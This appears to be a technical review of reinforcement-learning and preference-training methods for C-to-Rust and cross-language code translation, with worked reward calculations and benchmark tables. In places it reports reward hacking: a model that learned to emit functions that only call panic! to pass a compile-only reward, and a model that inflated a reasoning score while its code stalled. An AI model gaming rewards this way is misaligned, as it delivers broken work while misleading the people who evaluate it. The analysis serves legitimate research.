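The OORL paper objected that a test reward judges only the finished program. TRAVEL also scores the reasoning a model writes before its translation. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for translating C to Rust, where correct behaviour is only part of the goal.

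### Safe and unsafe Rust

A C program can read or write memory past the end of an array, or memory that it has already released. Luo and colleagues cite estimates that such errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases such as Microsoft's products and Android. Rust prevents most of these errors. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after its release, and the program checks array bounds as it runs.

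The compiler also rejects some harmless programs because it can't always verify that they are safe. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* therefore presents the keyword `unsafe` as a way to tell the compiler "Trust me, I know what I'm doing." Rust's documentation lists five things that only unsafe code may do, including following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address as in C. The compiler's other checks still apply to unsafe code.

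Suppose the C source program finds the smallest element of an array, given a pointer to the array and its length. This Rust translation keeps the pointer:

```rust
fn smallest(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut m = unsafe { *a };
    for i in 1..n {
        let x = unsafe { *a.add(i) };
        if x < m { m = x; }
    }
    m
}
```

This one uses a slice, a reference that carries the array's length with it:

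```rust
fn smallest(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut m = a[0];
    for &x in a {
        if x < m { m = x; }
    }
    m
}
```

Both versions compile and give the same results in ordinary tests. But if another part of the program passes the wrong length, the first version reads past the end of the array, just as the C program would. C2Rust, a rule-based translator, produces code like the first version. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that 97.94% of the lines C2Rust generated in its experiments were inside unsafe blocks. A reward based on compilation or test results would not penalise the unsafe code.

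### From five tests to a score for reasoning

TRAVEL trains a model in five steps:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger open model, writes five test inputs for each C function. Running the C code gives the expected outputs.
2. The same model reasons its way to a Rust translation in up to five steps. A tree search tries many alternative steps and scores each path by the test results it leads to.
3. A reward model learns to predict these scores.
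4. The policy learns by SFT to write the reasoning and the translation.
5. GRPO trains the policy further, with half the reward from tests and half from the reward model.

If a fault affects 10% of inputs, five random tests miss it 59% of the time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but cite earlier work in which five generated tests ran 87.20% of a program's lines on average. An input can also make the C program read past the end of an array. The expected output then depends on whatever was in memory, and a safe Rust translation that stops with an error fails the test.

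The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through the Go program AlphaGo. Each node in the tree is the reasoning so far, and each branch is a possible next step. The prompt asks the model to analyse the C code first and then apply rules for Rust, such as using references instead of raw pointers where possible. At each node, the search follows the step with the highest value of

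Q + c · π · √( parent visits / (1 + visits) )

- Q is the average test result of the translations reached through this step so far. A translation counts as +1 if it passes all five tests and −1 otherwise.
- π is the probability that the language model gives to the step.
- c is a constant. A higher c makes the search spend more time on steps it has rarely tried.

Suppose four translations of `smallest` start with the step "take the array as a slice", and three pass while one fails. The step's value is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A path's score is the average of its step values, so a path with values of 0.5, 1 and 1 scores 0.83. Suppose another path has the same first step, but its second step leads to a pass half the time and so has a value of 0. If that path ends in a correct translation, with a value of 1, it scores 0.5.

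The score measures how often similar reasoning led to code that passed. Nothing checks whether the reasoning is true, so a false statement that leads to passing code still scores well.

*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which judge the final result, from process rewards, which give feedback at each step. TRAVEL falls between the two because its search assigns a value to individual steps, but its reward model gives a single score to the C code, the whole reasoning path and the translation together. The problem OORL identifies with test rewards therefore remains, and training can make a sound step less likely because it was part of a failed attempt.

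### Adding the two rewards

The execution reward for a translation is

- −1 if it does not compile or passes no test
- otherwise the share of tests passed

With five tests, the first pass raises the reward by 1.2 and each further pass by only 0.2. This is an abrupt version of the concave reward in CodePivot. The full reward is

reward = 0.5 · execution reward + 0.5 · reasoning reward

If the reasoning reward stays between −1 and 1, like the search scores, a translation that fails every test can't outrank one that passes them all, but a partly correct translation can. For example, if `a[0]` passes three of the five tests, it outranks a correct translation whenever its reasoning reward is more than 0.4 higher.

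*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of sum on writing code from descriptions. When the reasoning score was added to the test reward, the model learned to raise its reasoning score to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while its programs stopped improving. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than counting it only for programs that passed every test. That strict condition gave an average pass@1 of 58.5% over several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for training on test results and output format alone.

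The reasoning score also lets the model learn from GRPO groups in which every candidate is correct, because the candidates' reasoning scores still differ.

TRAVEL has no such condition, but its accuracy did not stall in the same way. This may be partly because its reward model is given the translation as well as the reasoning, so a model can't raise its score with fine-sounding reasoning alone. Luo and colleagues do not report how accurately the reward model predicts test results. Judging reasoning is difficult. Fan and colleagues' best reward model picked the sounder of two reasoning texts in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

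### What each reward added

Luo and colleagues tested TRAVEL on 515 C programs from *xCodeEval* (2023), a benchmark that runs programs on unit tests. They trained three models with different parts of the method. The table gives percentages of the 515 programs:

| Training | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: compiled | CodeGemma 7B: correct | Qwen 3B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without reasoning | 67.18 | 83.30 | 65.63 | 48.16 |
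| SFT with reasoning | 68.35 | 87.77 | 66.99 | 57.86 |
| SFT, then execution reward | 70.29 | 88.74 | 69.71 | 58.06 |
| SFT, then reasoning reward | 70.10 | 88.54 | 68.35 | 55.92 |
| SFT, then both | 71.07 | 87.38 | 70.68 | 59.03 |

Each program counts for 0.19 points. For the 7B Qwen model, the execution reward alone added ten correct programs to the 352 after SFT, and including the reasoning reward added four more. For the other two models, the reasoning reward added five programs each. All three models improved with the reasoning reward, but the gains are so small that they could easily disappear if training were repeated.

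On its own, the reasoning reward did almost as well as the tests for the 7B Qwen model, with nine more correct programs than SFT. For the 3B model it did harm, with ten fewer. Since the reward model also reads the finished translation, even the good result may come from predicting whether the code works rather than from judging the reasoning. (NicheCodeTranslator uses a reward model for exactly that prediction.)

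Including the reasoning in the SFT examples helped the smallest model most. The 3B model produced 50 more correct programs, a far larger gain than it got from any reward, while the two 7B models each produced six or seven more.

Using both rewards slightly lowered the compilation rate. For the 7B Qwen model, 450 translations compiled, compared with 457 under the execution reward alone and 452 after SFT. Luo and colleagues suggest that the execution reward makes the model write cautious code, while the reasoning reward favours translations that are closer in meaning to the C code but less likely to compile. A simpler possible explanation is that the two rewards are added, so good reasoning can offset part of the penalty for a compile error.

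### General models on the same programs

Luo and colleagues describe the trained 7B model as competitive with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that scored 69.51%. By 2026, GPT-4o was a weak baseline. Their results also include GPT-5.4-mini, which *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes as a small, fast model for high-volume work. Without TRAVEL's training, GPT-5.4-mini translated 96.31% of the programs correctly. It got 19 programs wrong, compared with 149 for the TRAVEL model.

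None of the 7B TRAVEL model's translations contained unsafe code, compared with 5.83% of GPT-5.4-mini's. But the model already produced none after SFT, before the rewards were used, so the difference can't be attributed to the rewards.

xCodeEval has been public since 2023, so GPT-5.4-mini may have seen some of its programs in training. Its score also does not carry over to harder material. On another benchmark, SmartC2Rust-Bench, *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026) reports that 80% of the model's baseline translations compiled and 55% passed their tests. Larger general models can translate whole libraries. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved about 80 of the 100 library translations in CRUST-Bench without any compiler feedback. A specialised 7B model may still make sense for a company that wants to keep its code on its own computers, but on these programs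 TRAVEL's reward design mattered much less than the choice of model.

### Huawei and Linux kernel functions

Luo and colleagues also translated 100 C functions from Huawei's products and 107 from the Linux kernel. These functions had no tests, so the researchers measured only how many translations compiled and how many contained unsafe code (the unsafe rate). The table compares each model after SFT with the same model after reinforcement learning, in per cent:

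| Functions | Model | Compiled: SFT | Compiled: TRAVEL | Unsafe rate: SFT | Unsafe rate: TRAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Qwen 3B | 49.00 | 49.00 | 11.00 | 5.00 |
| Huawei | Qwen 7B | 51.00 | 54.00 | 10.00 | 19.00 |
| Huawei | CodeGemma 7B | 35.00 | 39.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Linux | Qwen 3B | 28.04 | 40.19 | 9.35 | 10.28 |
| Linux | Qwen 7B | 41.12 | 38.32 | 27.10 | 24.30 |
| Linux | CodeGemma 7B | 13.08 | 19.63 | 4.67 | 8.41 |

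The paper reports that TRAVEL lowers the unsafe rate by about 13 points on both sets, averaged over all the methods it was compared with, most of which only change the prompt. Compared with SFT, the unsafe rate rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three. Across all 621 translations, one more contained unsafe code after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

The largest change was for the 7B Qwen model on Huawei's code, where the unsafe rate rose from 10% to 19% and the average share of unsafe lines rose from 2.14% to 5.69%. With 100 functions and apparently one training run, part of this may be chance. Three more functions compiled, but it is unknown whether any of the additional translations were correct.

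### Safety as an objective outside the reward

Neither half of TRAVEL's reward measures unsafe code. The rules for safe Rust appear only in the search prompts. They influence the examples that the policy and the reward model learn from, but the scores come from tests alone. If a translation with raw pointers passes the tests, its reasoning gets the same score as the reasoning for a safe translation with the same test results.

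The execution reward alone can even favour unsafe code. Suppose that, of eight translations of a difficult function, two use raw pointers and pass every test, while six are meant to be safe but fail to compile. Each unsafe translation then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world but rewards only some of them, and resources are limited, so increasing one attribute requires reducing another. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute further to increase a rewarded one.

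An overlapping team ran an experiment close to this extreme. In *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO and rewarded only compilation. On 145 functions from larger projects, 97.9% of its translations compiled and none were correct. The model had learned to write functions that only call `panic!`, which stops the program with an error and compiles whatever the function's return type. When the reward also included test results, or similarity to a reference where no tests could run, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct.

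TRAVEL's unsafe rates do not show this slide. The theorem assumes that safety and test results always compete, but many C functions have a safe translation that passes every test. The training programs also came from xCodeEval, where the models wrote almost no unsafe code after SFT, so later training rarely had any to reinforce. The reward neither encouraged safe code nor consistently discouraged it.

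Adding safety to the reward would be fairly easy, since software can find unsafe code without running the program. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) uses a tool built on the Rust compiler to count unsafe blocks and the lines they cover. Counting lines matters because a model could otherwise lower its block count by putting a whole function into one large unsafe block. A penalty for unsafe code should apply only to translations that pass their tests, in keeping with Masud and colleagues' advice that correctness should guide secondary goals. A function that only calls `panic!` contains no unsafe code, so an unconditional penalty would favour it over a serious but failed attempt that uses some.

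Deciding how much unsafe code is acceptable is harder. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer as C does. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite before he merged it, yet about 4% of its Rust code was in unsafe blocks. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, many because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. When a model translates one function at a time, as TRAVEL does, its input often doesn't show whether a pointer comes from such a library or from code that will also move to Rust.

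## CTO: a learned comparison of source and translation

TRAVEL's reward model learned from the results of five tests per function. CTO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, computes its reward without tests, by combining the compiler's result with a score from a second model. That model estimates how close each translation is in meaning to the source program.

Wu and colleagues accept the compiler as a check on syntax, but they distrust the usual ways of checking whether a translation preserves meaning. Tests are too few to catch errors such as `A[0]`, and a program that doesn't compile fails them even if its logic is good. A reference translation is only one programmer's version. Because the source program defines what a correct translation must do, they argue that the reward should come from comparing each candidate directly with the source.

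### Training the semantic model

CTO uses the same encoder model to convert both the source program and the translation into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open encoder that already matches programs across languages well. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it and 13 other encoders on 3,712 contest problems, each solved in C++, Java and Python. Given one solution, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked a solution to the same problem in another language among its first ten results 94.2% of the time.

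Recognising that two programs address the same problem is easier than noticing that one of them has a bug. To teach the encoder the difference, Wu and colleagues trained it on groups of programs from XLCoST. Each group contains a source program x, its reference translation p (the positive example) and altered versions of the reference, n₁, n₂ and so on (the negative examples). The language model Qwen3-8B wrote the altered versions by making small changes meant to break the program's behaviour, such as turning `<` into `>`. The encoder then learns from a contrastive loss:

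loss = −log( exp(cos(x, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(x, p)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(x, nᵢ)/τ) ) )

The loss is small when the source is much closer to the reference than to any altered version. The constant τ sets how much small differences count. With τ = 0.05, if the source has a similarity of 0.90 to the reference and 0.88 to a single altered version, the loss is 0.51. If training lowers the 0.88 to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.02.

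*Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) used a similar loss, but its positive examples were automatically rewritten programs that behaved the same as the originals. CTO's only correct translation of each program is the reference, and every wrong one comes from Qwen3-8B. The encoder could therefore lower its loss partly by learning to recognise Qwen3-8B's style. Adding rewrites by Qwen3-8B that preserve behaviour as positive examples would remove this shortcut.

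Some of the negative examples may also be correct programs, since the paper describes no check that the alterations change behaviour. In early trials for *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) asked two versions of Claude Sonnet for faulty versions of Python functions, and 127 of 400 passed every test. In 40 of those cases, the model wrote in its description of the bug that the code was correct. Almost all of these failures came from requests for a different, wrong algorithm. After Kapoor and Khan switched to GPT-5.4 and allowed only six kinds of small edit, 3 of 4,112 faulty versions passed. CTO also asks for small changes, so its error rate may be well below a third, but Qwen3-8B is much weaker than GPT-5.4. Running each altered program alongside the reference would have caught many of the mistakes.

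### From similarity to a score

CTO converts each candidate's cosine similarity c into log(c/(1 − c)), which stretches differences near 1. It then subtracts the average over all candidates for the same source program and divides by the standard deviation. For three candidates, the calculation gives:

| Cosine similarity | log(c/(1 − c)) | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.08 |
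| 0.60 | 0.41 | −1.26 |

The average in the middle column is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.73.

The final score only measures how a candidate compares with the others in its group, so if all the candidates are wrong, the least bad one still gets a positive score. The division also removes the size of the differences. Similarities of 0.901, 0.900 and 0.898 give scores of 1.07, 0.26 and −1.33, almost as widely spread as those in the table. When all the candidates mean the same thing, the division therefore magnifies any small differences the encoder produces.

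### Pairs from the compiler

CTO begins with SFT on about 20,600 XLCoST program pairs in C++, Java and Python. The fine-tuned model then generates ten candidate translations of each source program, and CTO sorts them by whether they compile. It pairs a candidate that compiles with one that doesn't, choosing the two with the smallest text difference as measured by `git diff`. The candidate that compiles becomes the preferred translation, and the other becomes the rejected one.

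Pairing similar programs makes the training signal more specific. Suppose one candidate calls `min_element` correctly and another does the same but lacks a semicolon. Training on this pair teaches the policy to include the semicolon. If compiling and non-compiling candidates were paired at random, the broken `min_element` candidate might be paired with one that uses `A[0]`, and the policy would also learn to avoid `min_element`. That can still happen with similarity matching if the `A[0]` candidate is the most similar one that compiles.

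The procedure needs at least one candidate that compiles and one that doesn't among the ten. CodeT5, the smallest model in the experiments, produced few compilable translations from Python, which Wu and colleagues say made it harder to collect pairs. Pairs are also hard to collect from a very strong model, because a program whose ten translations all compile provides no pair, even if half of them are wrong.

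### Deriving the loss

CTO adds the semantic score to the DPO loss without training a separate policy for each objective. Let g(y) be the compiler reward for a translation y and s(y) its semantic score. The combined reward is

R(y) = α · g(y) + (1 − α) · s(y)

where α sets the balance between the two. Wu and colleagues use α = 0.5 throughout.

As in DPO, let w be the preferred translation, l the rejected one and r(y) the log-ratio log(π/π₀). The best policy for the combined reward satisfies

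β · ( r(w) − r(l) ) = α · ( g(w) − g(l) ) + (1 − α) · ( s(w) − s(l) )

Solving for the difference in compiler reward gives

g(w) − g(l) = (β/α) · ( r(w) − r(l) ) − ((1 − α)/α) · ( s(w) − s(l) )

The compiler alone chose the winner of each pair. The probability that w beats l should therefore depend only on the compiler reward, as σ( g(w) − g(l) ). Substituting the right-hand side and setting α = 0.5 gives CTO's loss:

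loss = −log σ( 2β · ( r(w) − r(l) ) − ( s(w) − s(l) ) )

In one step of this derivation, the paper instead makes the probability depend on the combined reward, σ( R(w) − R(l) ). Because R(w) − R(l) equals β · ( r(w) − r(l) ), the semantic scores would cancel out and leave the ordinary DPO loss. This step is probably a notation error, since the paper's final formula is correct if preferences depend on the compiler reward alone.

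Zhou, Liu and colleagues had already derived the same loss in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which the CTO paper does not cite. They wanted to balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness in chat models, and state that each set of preferences depends on one goal's reward. They also prove that the loss leads to the best policy for the combined reward.

That proof assumes that the probability of winning reflects the size of the reward difference. But a program that compiles always beats one that doesn't. In the formula, a certain win corresponds to an infinite difference in compiler reward, which no finite semantic score can outweigh. The compiler result therefore always determines which translation training favours, even with equal weights (α = 0.5).

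### How the semantic gap changes a pair

The semantic score instead decides how strongly training favours it. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ( s(w) − s(l) ), times the constant 2β. The table uses the three scores calculated above:

| Similarity of the translation that compiles | Similarity of the one that doesn't | Semantic gap | Starting weight |
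|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +2.45 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | +1.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −1.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | −2.45 | 0.08 |

If the translation that compiles also has the better semantic score, the policy has to separate the two further before the loss becomes small. If the rejected translation has the better score, the loss starts small and the pair has little influence.

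Suppose `A[0]` compiles and has a similarity of 0.60, while the broken `min_element` version has 0.90. Their pair gets a weight of 0.08, less than a sixth of the weight of a pair with equal scores. CTO weakens the updates from this pair but can't reverse them, so each one still wrongly makes `A[0]` more likely relative to `min_element`.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses a loss of the same form for a different purpose. It subtracts an offset that grows with the difference in quality between the two answers, so a clear winner needs a larger gap in probability than a narrow one. Setting the offset to zero gives ordinary DPO. In this method, the same score determines both the winner and the offset, whereas CTO uses the compiler to pick the winner and the semantic model to set the offset. The compiler and the semantic model can disagree,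 so CTO's offset can be negative.

The pairs also limit what the policy can learn from CTO. Every rejected translation fails to compile, so a translation that compiles but gives wrong results is never rejected. As a result, no pair contrasts `A[0]` with a working `min_element`. The policy can learn the difference only indirectly, if pairs whose preferred translation is correct tend to have more weight than pairs whose preferred translation is wrong. The loss also works with the roles swapped, so that the semantic model chooses the preferred translation and the compiler supplies the offset. That version could reject `A[0]`, but Wu and colleagues chose the compiler to label the pairs because its labels are more reliable.

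### Results on two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained CodeT5 and two models with 7 billion parameters, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and tested them on translation between C++, Java and Python. The table gives pass@1 in per cent for the two larger models, averaged over the six translation directions. The first row shows the models after SFT, and each later row adds one form of preference training:

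| Training | TransCoder-Test: Qwen | TransCoder-Test: CodeLlama | HumanEval-X: Qwen | HumanEval-X: CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.8 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 66.6 |
| Reference as preferred answer | 87.3 | 80.9 | 75.5 | 66.3 |
| Compiler pairs only | 88.4 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 68.3 |
| Compiler pairs and CodeBLEU | 88.4 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Compiler pairs and CodeBERTScore | 88.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 68.6 |
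| Compiler pairs and semantic model (CTO) | 89.7 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |

CTO has the highest average in every column. It also raised CodeT5 from 71.7% to 74.0% on TransCoder-Test and from 43.1% to 45.5% on HumanEval-X. But PPOCoder's reward lowered most of CodeT5's scores in the same paper.

The six directions of TransCoder-Test contain 2,826 tasks. The Qwen model solved 2,454 of them after SFT, 2,498 after ordinary DPO on pairs judged by the compiler, and 2,535 with full CTO. The compiler pairs therefore account for 44 of the 81 additional tasks solved, and the semantic model accounts for the other 37.

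One task on HumanEval-X is worth 0.6 points, so small differences in a single direction mean little. For example, CTO's gain over SFT in translation from Java to Python is one task. With the semantic model, CTO solved 13 more of the 984 tasks than with compiler pairs alone.

Adding the semantic model had a small but consistent effect. Across both larger models, both benchmarks and all six translation directions, it raised the score in 22 of 24 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. This pattern is better evidence than any single score, though the comparisons are not independent, because the same problems appear in several directions. Wu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the averages would vary by chance.

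The CTO paper also doesn't report compilation rates. The semantic model should mainly improve logic, but giving a pair more weight also teaches the policy more about compile errors. Without the rates, we can't tell whether the 37 additional tasks come from better logic, fewer compile errors or both.

The paper also tests two other preference methods. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the DPO loss to reduce overfitting. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the frozen copy of the model and, as *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes, adds a target margin between the two answers. With either method, the Qwen model scored 88.8% on TransCoder-Test, slightly above DPO on compiler pairs and 0.9 points below CTO.

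On HumanEval-X, IPO and SimPO both appear to fail badly, but only when translating into Java. The Qwen model's score from C++ to Java fell from 84.76% after SFT to 44.51% with either method, and its score from Python to Java fell from 70.12% to about 34%. Its scores in the other four directions changed by less than three points. CodeLlama shows the same pattern. Two different losses are unlikely to damage the model's logic so similarly, so the cause may be something simpler, such as Java output in a format the benchmark's test program does not accept. Until someone checks this, the HumanEval-X results are weak evidence that CTO's loss is better than IPO or SimPO.

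### CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore as training signals

To test the semantic model, Wu and colleagues replaced its score with two measures that compare each candidate with the reference, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore. CodeBERTScore uses embeddings of individual tokens. It matches each token in the candidate with the most similar token in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two average similarities (Naik, 2024, *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*). A renamed variable can then still count as a close match.

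Neither CodeBLEU nor CodeBERTScore helped much. With CodeBLEU, the Qwen model solved 2,498 tasks on TransCoder-Test, the same number as with compiler pairs alone. With CodeBERTScore, it solved six more. On HumanEval-X, the model solved four more tasks with CodeBLEU and six more with CodeBERTScore. Both measures slightly lowered CodeLlama's average on TransCoder-Test because its Python-to-Java score fell by more than five points, although most other directions improved.

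Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, found a likely reason. They scored pairs of Python programs that behaved the same but had different code, and pairs in which a small edit had changed the behaviour. The equivalent pairs averaged 0.49 on CodeBLEU and 0.89 on CodeBERTScore, while the non-equivalent pairs averaged 0.97 and 0.99. Both measures therefore scored broken near-copies higher, on average, than correct programs written differently. Naik found that scores of this type correlated at only 0.16 with whether programs passed their tests, but at 0.72 with how little editing the programs needed to match the reference.

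In CTO, such a score gives more weight to pairs in which the translation that compiles also looks more like the reference. This may do little harm when the candidates have similar logic, but the score provides little information about how the code behaves.

The semantic model did better than both measures, but the experiment doesn't show that comparing candidates with the source program was the reason. Unlike CTO's encoder, CodeBERTScore compares candidates with the reference and wasn't trained on deliberately broken programs. The difference in training could matter more. Dristi and Dwyer found that adding examples of misleading similarity to the training data of CodeScore, another learned measure, reduced its error on new examples of that kind by up to 85%. A fairer test would use CTO's trained encoder to compare candidates with the reference. If this worked as well as comparing them with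 the source, the improvement would be due to training on the broken programs.

### The reference as the preferred answer

DPO can also use the reference translation as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. This requires neither a compiler nor a semantic model. Wu and colleagues tried this, rejecting outputs that did not match the reference and using XLCoST's one example test per program as an additional guide.

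It worked less well than the compiler pairs. On TransCoder-Test, the Qwen model solved 13 more tasks than it had after SFT, but on HumanEval-X it solved two fewer. CodeLlama gained 1.3 points on TransCoder-Test and lost 0.3 on HumanEval-X.

A correct output may become the rejected answer, for example if it calls `min_element` and the reference uses a loop. The example test can help exclude such programs, but it can't identify a wrong output that passes. Another problem is that a programmer wrote the reference, while the policy wrote the rejected answer. The reference may have variable names or layout that the policy would rarely produce, so the policy can lower the DPO loss by imitating the programmer's style. Compiler pairs avoid this style difference because the policy wrote both candidates.

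Wu and colleagues describe this experiment as CTO without syntax and take its lower scores as evidence that CTO needs both objectives. However, the experiment leaves out the semantic model as well as the compiler. It shows that the reference is a weak preferred answer, but doesn't test the semantic model alone. That would require using the model to rank the ten candidates and then training with DPO on the resulting pairs.

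### How independent is the score from the references?

CTO's central claim is that its semantic reward comes from the source program and avoids the weaknesses of references. This is true during scoring, when the encoder takes only the source and the candidate as input. The reward can therefore score translations of programs that have no reference, which CodeBLEU cannot do.

During training, though, the references define what counts as equivalent. If a reference contains a bug, the encoder learns to place the buggy program close to the source. One bad reference has less influence than it would in a direct comparison, because the encoder learns from thousands of pairs. A mistake that recurs throughout XLCoST, such as a consistent difference in rounding between two languages, would still affect the scores.

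The dependence is stronger because the training stages share data. The encoder trains for five passes on XLCoST references, which pulls each source program's embedding towards that of its reference. CTO then uses the encoder to score new translations of source programs from the same dataset. A candidate's embedding may therefore be close to the source's only because the candidate resembles the reference used in training. The policy was also trained on these references during SFT, so some of its candidates may be near-copies of them.

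Wu and colleagues argue that there is no leakage because the encoder scores the policy's candidates, not the references, and never sees the benchmarks. Scoring only candidates doesn't rule out an effect from references the encoder remembers. The encoder has also probably seen some of TransCoder-Test, which shares functions with XLCoST. This overlap helps the SFT model too, so it inflates the scores more than it distorts the comparison between SFT and CTO. Training the encoder on one half of XLCoST and building preference pairs from the other would show how well the semantic score works on unfamiliar programs.

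### What the semantic model can tell apart

The paper doesn't measure how often the semantic model scores a correct translation above a wrong one. It offers three kinds of indirect evidence: the variety of errors in the altered programs, the policy's benchmark scores, and a plot in which embeddings from different languages mix rather than cluster separately. The plot shows that the encoder groups programs by something other than language, but not that it separates correct translations from incorrect ones.

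A direct test is feasible, because *CodeScore-R* (2024), an earlier measure that also uses contrastive learning, compared its scores with test results for Java and Python programs, including translations. Results for a related measure, CodeScore, suggest that such a test is worth doing. CodeScore learned from the results of running programs, and *DIFUZZI* (2026) checked it on Python pairs whose true similarity in behaviour was known. The correlation between CodeScore's scores and the true similarity was 0.52 for ordinary pairs but only 0.31 when one program was a slightly altered copy of the other.

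Small alterations matter especially for CTO because it chooses the two most similar candidates. Encoders without special training handle such cases badly. Kapoor and Khan gave encoders an English description of a Python function, the correct function, and up to four versions that each contained one faulty edit. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger model related to CTO's encoder, ranked at least one faulty version above the correct one for 78.4% of the descriptions, compared with about 80% expected from random ordering.

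Changing a program's behaviour can also affect its embedding less than rewriting it without changing its behaviour. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared functions containing a security hole with their repaired versions and found typical similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 across several encoders. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, programs that GPT-5.4 had heavily rewritten without changing their behaviour had average similarities to the originals of 0.90 to 0.97 under Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Adding code that never runs lowered the similarity most. These figures come from different encoders and programs, so the comparison is rough. But an encoder with this pattern would score a tidy translation with a serious bug above a correct one with an unused helper function.

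CTO's contrastive training addresses this weakness and may have made the encoder much better at detecting faults. Kapoor and Khan cite work in which similar training, on altered programs that tests had confirmed to behave differently, made encoders more accurate at detecting whether two programs do the same thing. CTO's training does less to correct the opposite error. It includes no correct programs that look unlike the reference, so it doesn't directly teach the encoder to ignore harmless differences.

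The way CTO builds pairs also limits how much this matters. If two candidates differ only by a missing semicolon, they mean the same thing, so the ideal semantic gap is zero and CTO works like DPO on compiler pairs. An encoder error changes the pair's weight, but the compiler result still determines which candidate is preferred.

### The missing comparison with better tests

The argument for a learned score starts from the shortage of tests in XLCoST, but TransCoder-ST and CodePivot both generated tests for large training sets. Wu and colleagues do not compare CTO with a reward based on many tests. Their only experiment that trains with tests combines the single example test with the reference as the preferred answer.

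Such a comparison could start from the same ten candidates and run each source program on perhaps a hundred generated inputs. DPO would then prefer translations that match all the outputs over those that don't, so a translation such as `A[0]` could lose to a working one even though both compile. The compiler and the semantic model would still be useful when all ten candidates fail. If the test-based pairs led to clearly better translations, the semantic model would mainly be an option for code that can't run. If CTO did equally well, it would be more practical, because scoring with a small encoder needs no test inputs or sandbox.

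The benchmarks have the same weakness that Wu and colleagues criticise in training data. A fault that affects 10% of inputs would go undetected 35% of the time with ten random tests, the average on TransCoder-Test, and 48% of the time with seven, about the average on HumanEval-X. CTO was not trained on these tests, so it could not have learned to exploit them, and false passes can raise the scores of every method in the comparison. False passes could also hide part of CTO's benefit if the semantic model reduces faults that the benchmarks rarely detect. Running the finished translations on a few hundred more inputs per task would reveal many of these faults without further training.

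## NicheCodeTranslator: a reward model trained on test results

In August 2026, Yuki and colleagues introduced NicheCodeTranslator, which scores translations with a model trained on test results. They ran about 10.7 million translations, trained the reward model to tell those that passed from those that failed, and then used its scores as the reward in GRPO. CTO's semantic model, by contrast, learns from deliberately broken programs that are never run.

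Yuki and colleagues chose this design because of the number of languages. NicheCodeTranslator translates each of 25 languages, from JavaScript to Ada, into the other 24, which makes 600 directions. They argue that running tests in all of them during training would be slow, and that an unexpected error in any one language's environment could disrupt the training.

### Tests in 25 languages

Yuki and colleagues first built the tests in Python. They took 10,000 problems, each solved by a single function, from KodCode, a collection of synthetic Python exercises. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, wrote about 25 tests per program in a simple form such as `assert smallest([3, 1, 2]) == 1`. The researchers ran each test on the KodCode solution and kept those that passed. This removes tests with wrong guesses about the output, but it doesn't catch bugs in the KodCode solution itself. They then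 dropped programs with fewer than five tests left, and the remaining programs have 11.4 tests on average.

Languages such as Java also need a type for every input and output, which software infers from the tests. The test above, for example, takes a list of integers and returns an integer. If other tests for the same function use decimals, the problem yields a second program with decimal types. This is how 9,127 problems became 11,124 programs.

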